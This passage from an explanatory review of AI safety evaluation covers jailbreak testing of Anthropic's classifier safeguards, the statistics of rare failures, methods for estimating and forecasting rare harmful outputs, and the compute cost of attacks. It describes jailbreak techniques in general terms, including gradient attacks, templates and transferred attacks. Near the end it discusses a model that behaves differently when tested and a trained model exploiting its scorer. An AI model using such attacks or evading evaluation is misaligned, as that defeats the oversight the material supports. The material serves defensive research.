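Many of those reports relied on lists of old attacks, which a defence can stop just as the 2023 version of KataGo stopped the 2022 adversary. Researchers had already learned from work on images that stopping known attacks doesn't make a defence robust, because simple variants of those attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues think the field forgot this when attention moved to language models. They want testers to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker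 knows exactly how the protection works and has plenty of computing power, and they want skilled people among the testers.

The researchers tested whether each of the 12 defences holds against a well-equipped attacker, but did not measure how much extra work it causes, so the defences may still be useful. They also tested each defence by itself, while companies usually combine several. Still, anyone reading a claim of near-perfect protection now has good reason to ask whether the testers knew the defence's design and how long they kept trying to break it.

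### Classifier safeguards for chatbots

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results from tests in which people adapted their attacks to the defence for money. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of classifiers that guard a chatbot. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The classifiers were meant to block "universal" jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Anthropic focused on these because an amateur who wants to build a weapon would need many correct answers and could not tell which ones were wrong.

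In the first test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. A programming error made one participant appear to succeed by letting a little more text through after the classifier had flagged a response. However, the prototype refused so many harmless requests that Sharma and colleagues did not consider it ready for use.

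Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives results for a more practical version of the classifiers. They cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The chatbot refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000, and took 23.7% more computation to run.

The 4.4% figure is an average over attempts. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in 16 tries. A test against people who keep trying is therefore more informative. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the system for a week. The 339 participants who answered at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. For five days nobody got through all eight questions, and then four people did, one of them with a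 universal jailbreak.

Anthropic points out that the exercise favoured attackers in two ways. Participants learned immediately from a program whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker could find out only by trying the instructions. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have blocked each jailbreak as it appeared.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further weaknesses in the original design and tests several replacements. The first was a single classifier that reads the question and the answer together. It was more secure but needed about 50% more computation than the original pair, so the next version added a lighter classifier that screens every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the total, to the stronger one. In the final design, the first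 check is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the chatbot's internal calculations while it writes. This resembles Christiano's transparency route, although the probe is used to detect dangerous content, not harmful aims.

The next table counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The figures for the final design come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

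| Design | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One check on both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheap check first, stronger check if suspicious | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| The same, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The trend is encouraging, but the last figure is based on a single vulnerability. If the final design had been no better than the first, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The comparison is also imperfect because Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests.

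Paid testing can also miss jailbreaks. No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. For the final design, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that nobody had found one in over 1,700 hours of testing.

The reduction in wrongful refusals and added computation is clearer than the gain in security. The final design adds about 1% to the computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. That is about 500 refusals in a million harmless conversations, compared with about 3,800 extra refusals under the 2025 version. Companies have less reason to weaken or drop a safeguard that customers rarely notice.

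Jailbreaks that get past a model's safeguards can also leave the attacker with advice from a much less able model. Two that Cunningham and colleagues examined reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of very difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. But the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find others that weaken the model less.

Government testers provide a check on the company's own figures. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. For requests about biological weapons, the time they needed to find one rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, between two models released six months apart. Only certain models and certain kinds of request showed such gains.

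### How tractable the work has been

The more encouraging results come from systems that could decline to answer without becoming much less useful. Redwood's filter could reject a sentence and request another. Anthropic's classifiers guard a field that few ordinary users ask about, so excessive refusals affect few people. Attackers still succeed a large share of the time against Go programs and image classifiers, which have to respond to every input. Progress will probably be slower where harmful and legitimate requests look alike, as they often do in computer security.

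The record is discouraging for an operator who wants a guarantee. These projects certified robustness only against small changes to images, and researchers who kept attacking a fixed defence usually broke it. But attacks now take considerably more effort, and how much that helps depends on how quickly the defender responds.

If a group takes S hours to find a jailbreak, and the company blocks it R hours after the group starts to use it, the group has a working jailbreak for a share R/(R + S) of the time. If the company takes a day to respond and a jailbreak takes 10 minutes to find, the share is 99%. A 40-fold increase in search time, to nearly seven hours, lowers it only to 78%, while a search of 100 hours lowers it to 19%. If the company takes a month to respond, the share is 88% even with a 100-hour search. Better classifiers and faster repair each make the other more valuable, and outsiders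 can't estimate the share if a company publishes its attack tests but not its repair times.

The results are less informative about AI systems with harmful aims of their own. In all of these experiments, the attackers were people or programs that people had built to attack, and the systems under attack were not trying to fail. The Go experiments come closest to FAR AI's worry that a model in training will exploit the model that scores it. An adversary with less than 5% of KataGo's training computation beat a hardened version of KataGo in most games at moderate look-ahead, whereas developers often give the model in training more computation than the model that scores it. Developers also cannot ban a model in training as they could ban a user's account, and they can repair the exploit only if somebody notices it.

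## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

A worst-case target gives developers little to measure their progress by. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in Anthropic's first classifier design and one in the last. If they find none in the next design, the count cannot fall further, however much later versions improve. A count of zero can mean that the system has no weaknesses, that its weaknesses are very rare, or that the testers looked in the wrong places. A more useful metric would keep changing as the system became safer, such as an estimate of how rarely the system fails or how much effort it takes to make it fail.

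### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. After n clean trials, a tester can ask how high p could be and still leave a 5% chance of such a record. That value of p satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

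p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.3% after a thousand trials without a failure, and about three in a million after a million such trials.

Showing that a rate is below one in a billion therefore takes about three billion trials without a failure, or 95 years at one a second. An AI developer can finish in 35 days by running 1,000 copies of a model at once. But a single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and if the developer repairs the fault, the count has to start again because the repaired system is a different one. The developer also needs a way to recognise failures. If an automatic checker misses half of them, the bound doubles. If it raises one false alarm per million trials, people have to read 3,000 harmless transcripts.

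The amount of testing needed also grows with expected use. To keep the chance of any failure over N uses to 1%, p must be at most about 0.01/N, and the rule of three then requires 300N trials without a failure, or 300 times the expected use.

### What engineers learned from life-critical software

Aviation engineers were facing this problem by the early 1990s. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software whose chance of failing on a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A program that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Observing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and according to the paper, budgets rarely allowed more than ten.

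Butler and Finelli then examined two shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They fitted a trend to these figures and calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

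The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But independence is also too hard to test. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so that joint failures should occur about once in 3 billion hours. If they really occur once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal none, and the tester will overrate the system by a factor of hundreds. In an experiment where joint failures were common enough to observe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence predicts.

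Butler and Finelli saw two options, to accept lower reliability targets or to stop trying to prove reliability by experiment, and found neither appealing. Littlewood and Strigini also concluded in 1993 that testing could not establish ultra-high dependability in advance. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical systems but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

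Some engineers turned to mathematical proof instead. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that life-critical systems need formal methods, and that these are practical only if engineers design the system to suit them. Engineers can do this for a small program that limits an AI agent's payments, but not for a large language model.

Systems that people use rarely and can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could meet their target after 16 days of testing. An AI system that approves one large transaction a month might qualify if its developer could produce enough realistic transactions and knew the right answer to each.

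### Estimating rare outputs without observing them

A count of failures leaves out how close the model came to failing on the other inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), tried to use that information in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They wanted to estimate how often a model would produce a particular output on inputs from a precisely defined distribution, when the output was too rare to appear in a sample of practical size.

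Wu and Hilton tested their methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of random tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), drawn for example from English text or Python code. A model "failed" when it chose one particular token as the next one. To learn the true failure rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They selected up to 256 tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

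The first approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the target token more likely. To correct for this, it weights each input by its ordinary probability divided by its altered one. Suppose the altered distribution makes the failing inputs 10,000 times as common as usual, and 3 in 1,000 samples fail. Each failure counts as one ten-thousandth, so the estimated rate is 3 in 10 million. One version of the method adjusts each token position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, guided by the same kind of gradient that attackers use to find jailbreaks. If none of the sampled inputs fails, the estimate is zero.

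The second approach needs no failing input. Wu and Hilton ran the model on ordinary inputs and recorded its internal activations just before it chose a token. They split each activation into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else. Assuming the two parts vary independently, they combined every first part with every second part.

Suppose the model outputs the target only when both parts are unusually strong, and each is that strong on one input in 10,000. Among 65,536 inputs, each part will be strong about six or seven times, almost certainly never on the same input. But pairing every recorded first part with every recorded second part gives about 4.3 billion pairs. About 43 of them contain two strong parts, which gives an estimated rate of one in 100 million. The true rate is higher if strong first parts tend to occur with strong second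 parts.

The next table converts Wu and Hilton's average errors into factors, so a value of 9 means that estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of about nine.

| Model | One constant guess for every token | Recombined activations | Search, positions separate | Search, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 13 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 layers | 14 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 layers | 14 | 9 | 7 | 5 |

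All the methods beat the constant guess, and searching for failures beat recombining activations. Running the recombination method on many more samples improved it only up to a point, and Wu and Hilton attributed this limit to the independence assumption.

These figures overstate the methods' accuracy. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring formula cannot handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to the true rates. That adjustment is impossible when the true rates are unknown. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the methods on the same models without it. The searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Recombination avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

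Parulekar and Liu proposed a third approach that breaks a rare event into common steps. A one-in-a-billion event can be the product of nine steps that each succeed one time in ten, and each step is easy to measure. Their method starts with many activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies them, changes the copies at random while keeping them typical of the model's activations, and repeats until they produce the token. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate, which may suit a safety auditor.

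The reference rates are themselves uncertain. A token with a rate of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so Parulekar and Liu calculate a standard error of about 48% for its reference rate. They also warn that their method may count activations that no real text could cause, and they offer its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified bounds.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods that need no failing input, even though search had performed better, because some failures are practically impossible to find. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy because the outputs are effectively random. Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated failure probability. With a search method, this amounts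 to ordinary adversarial training, but with an estimate based on activations, it could make failures less likely even if no adversary had found them.

Later work has extended both approaches. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to complete harmful answers. It alters a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, samples from the altered model, and reweights the results to estimate how often the original model would give such answers. ARC's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates a network's average output from its parameters, without running it on samples. This method outperformed sampling, but on simple, untrained networks with random parameters.

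### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries

A developer could also test a model on a small sample of queries and forecast how it would behave on a much larger one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a project led by Anthropic researchers. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that the model refuses 9,999 times may get a harmful answer on the ten-thousandth. The researchers call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They measure it by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its words or by asking the same query many times.

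The method then converts each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that these points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives an estimate of the worst query's score in a much larger set.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same amount. Suppose the top 1% of test queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% of at least 1 in 10,000. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful answer. Between these two thresholds, −log₁₀ p falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Reducing it by another third for each further factor of ten gives a probability of about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000, 1 in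 60 for the worst in 100,000 and 1 in 15 for the worst in a million.

For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making it. They forecast the risk from samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared the forecasts with what happened on larger sets. They also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant and tested whether any of them made the assistant choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries in a sample, not just the ten highest. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

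| Forecast | Ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests that often succeed (samples of 1,000) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (samples of 1,000) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of instructions that cause a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The baseline, which extrapolates from typical queries, had much larger errors than the main method and underestimated the worst request's probability 72% of the time, compared with 34%. Good average behaviour was therefore a poor guide to the worst queries, even without an adaptive attacker. The average error for the worst request was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, but 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad forecasts accounts for much of the average.

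Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses harmful answers worded differently. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient. The average error fell to 0.17, and they correctly forecast in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

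The forecasts covered query sets at most about 1,000 times larger than the test sample. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for billions of queries, but nobody has checked, because that would require billions of test queries. Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolation applies here too, since ten points on a line can show that a trend is wrong within the tested range but not that it continues far beyond it.

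### Measuring the cost of an attack

A failure rate means little when an attacker chooses the inputs, so Ehghaghi and colleagues proposed in June 2026 to measure how much computation the attacker needs to succeed half the time. They add up the arithmetic operations for every model involved in an attack, including any that rewrites prompts or judges answers. Running a model on a text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, and calculating gradients takes about twice as many.

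Measuring the computation an attack needs can reveal differences that success rates don't show. Three kinds of attack succeeded on every request within ten steps against a version of Tulu 3 without safety training. But the gradient attack GCG needed more than six times as much computation as stock jailbreak templates to reach a 50% success rate, so the templates are the more urgent concern for defenders. When a second model reworded the requests, the original Qwen3-4B held up better than its safety-trained version against attackers with little computation, but worse against those with more.

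This metric also can't distinguish between attacks that never reach 50% success within the budget, because Ehghaghi and colleagues record the computation they need as infinite. They therefore also report the average success per unit of computation. For Tulu 3 after training on example answers, the computation needed was recorded as infinite for both GCG and rewording, but rewording gained about seven times as much success per unit of computation.

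When testers search for a jailbreak and find none, the rule of three can help estimate how long finding one would take. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate, T hours without success give a 95% lower confidence bound of T/3 hours on the average search time. Testers spent 1,700 hours on Anthropic's latest classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, so the lower bound would be about 570 hours. This bound applies only to attackers about as skilled as the testers.

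An attack can still be cheap after a large relative increase in its cost. Running GCG on 200 harmful requests took Ehghaghi and colleagues between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor. At $2 an hour, each request would cost 3 to 10 cents. Raising that cost twentyfold would deter few people who wanted instructions for a weapon, though it might matter to a spammer who needs millions of answers. Ehghaghi and colleagues recommend that future work weigh the attacker's cost against the value of what the attack produces.

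### What breaks the estimates

Each of these estimates describes the conditions under which it was made, so even three billion trials without a failure are much weaker evidence if the inputs change afterwards. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and suggest drawing the test queries from earlier usage or a small public trial. That helps when customers behave much as they did before. Wu and Hilton's methods also need a stated distribution, but the tester can choose one broad enough to include inputs that nobody expects.

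Testing on a broad distribution of prompts doesn't protect against an attacker with a new idea. Suppose a tester draws prompts of 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, so that each possible prompt has a probability of about 10^−94. If exactly one of them makes the model reveal everything it knows about nerve agents, an estimator that can measure failure rates down to one in a billion will correctly give a negligible rate, but the model will still be unsafe once somebody publishes the prompt. Forecasts from past queries also miss a new kind of jailbreak, because none of the test queries resembles it.

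Attack cost accounts for deliberate search, but only for the attacks that the tester ran. Ehghaghi and colleagues used three known attacks that did not adapt to the model's defences, so someone may find a cheaper one. An attacker can also reuse an attack developed on another model. Text that Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised against a model with half a billion parameters also broke a different model, 16 times larger, on 15% of requests.

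The rule of three assumes independent trials, so correlated failures can make its bound too low. A developer who runs 3,000 scenarios a million times each has three billion trials, but if failure depends only on the scenario, the bound is one in 1,000 rather than one in a billion. Jones and colleagues also assume independence when they calculate the chance of at least one harmful output. That assumption fits users acting separately better than a group that copies whatever worked last time.

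Most of these methods fail on a model that behaves differently when tested. Its elicitation probabilities would be low for every test query, so the ten highest scores would not show how it behaves outside testing. Attackers who never recreate the triggering condition would report that failures take a lot of effort to find.

Wu and Hilton suggest their estimation methods partly for this case. A tester would choose a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small, and estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. To avoid false alarms, the definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident. The tester would not have to guess what the model treats as a sign that it is no longer in a test. But the estimate would have to be accurate at extremely low probabilities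 and for long sequences of actions, and the published tests cover single tokens from models with at most four layers.
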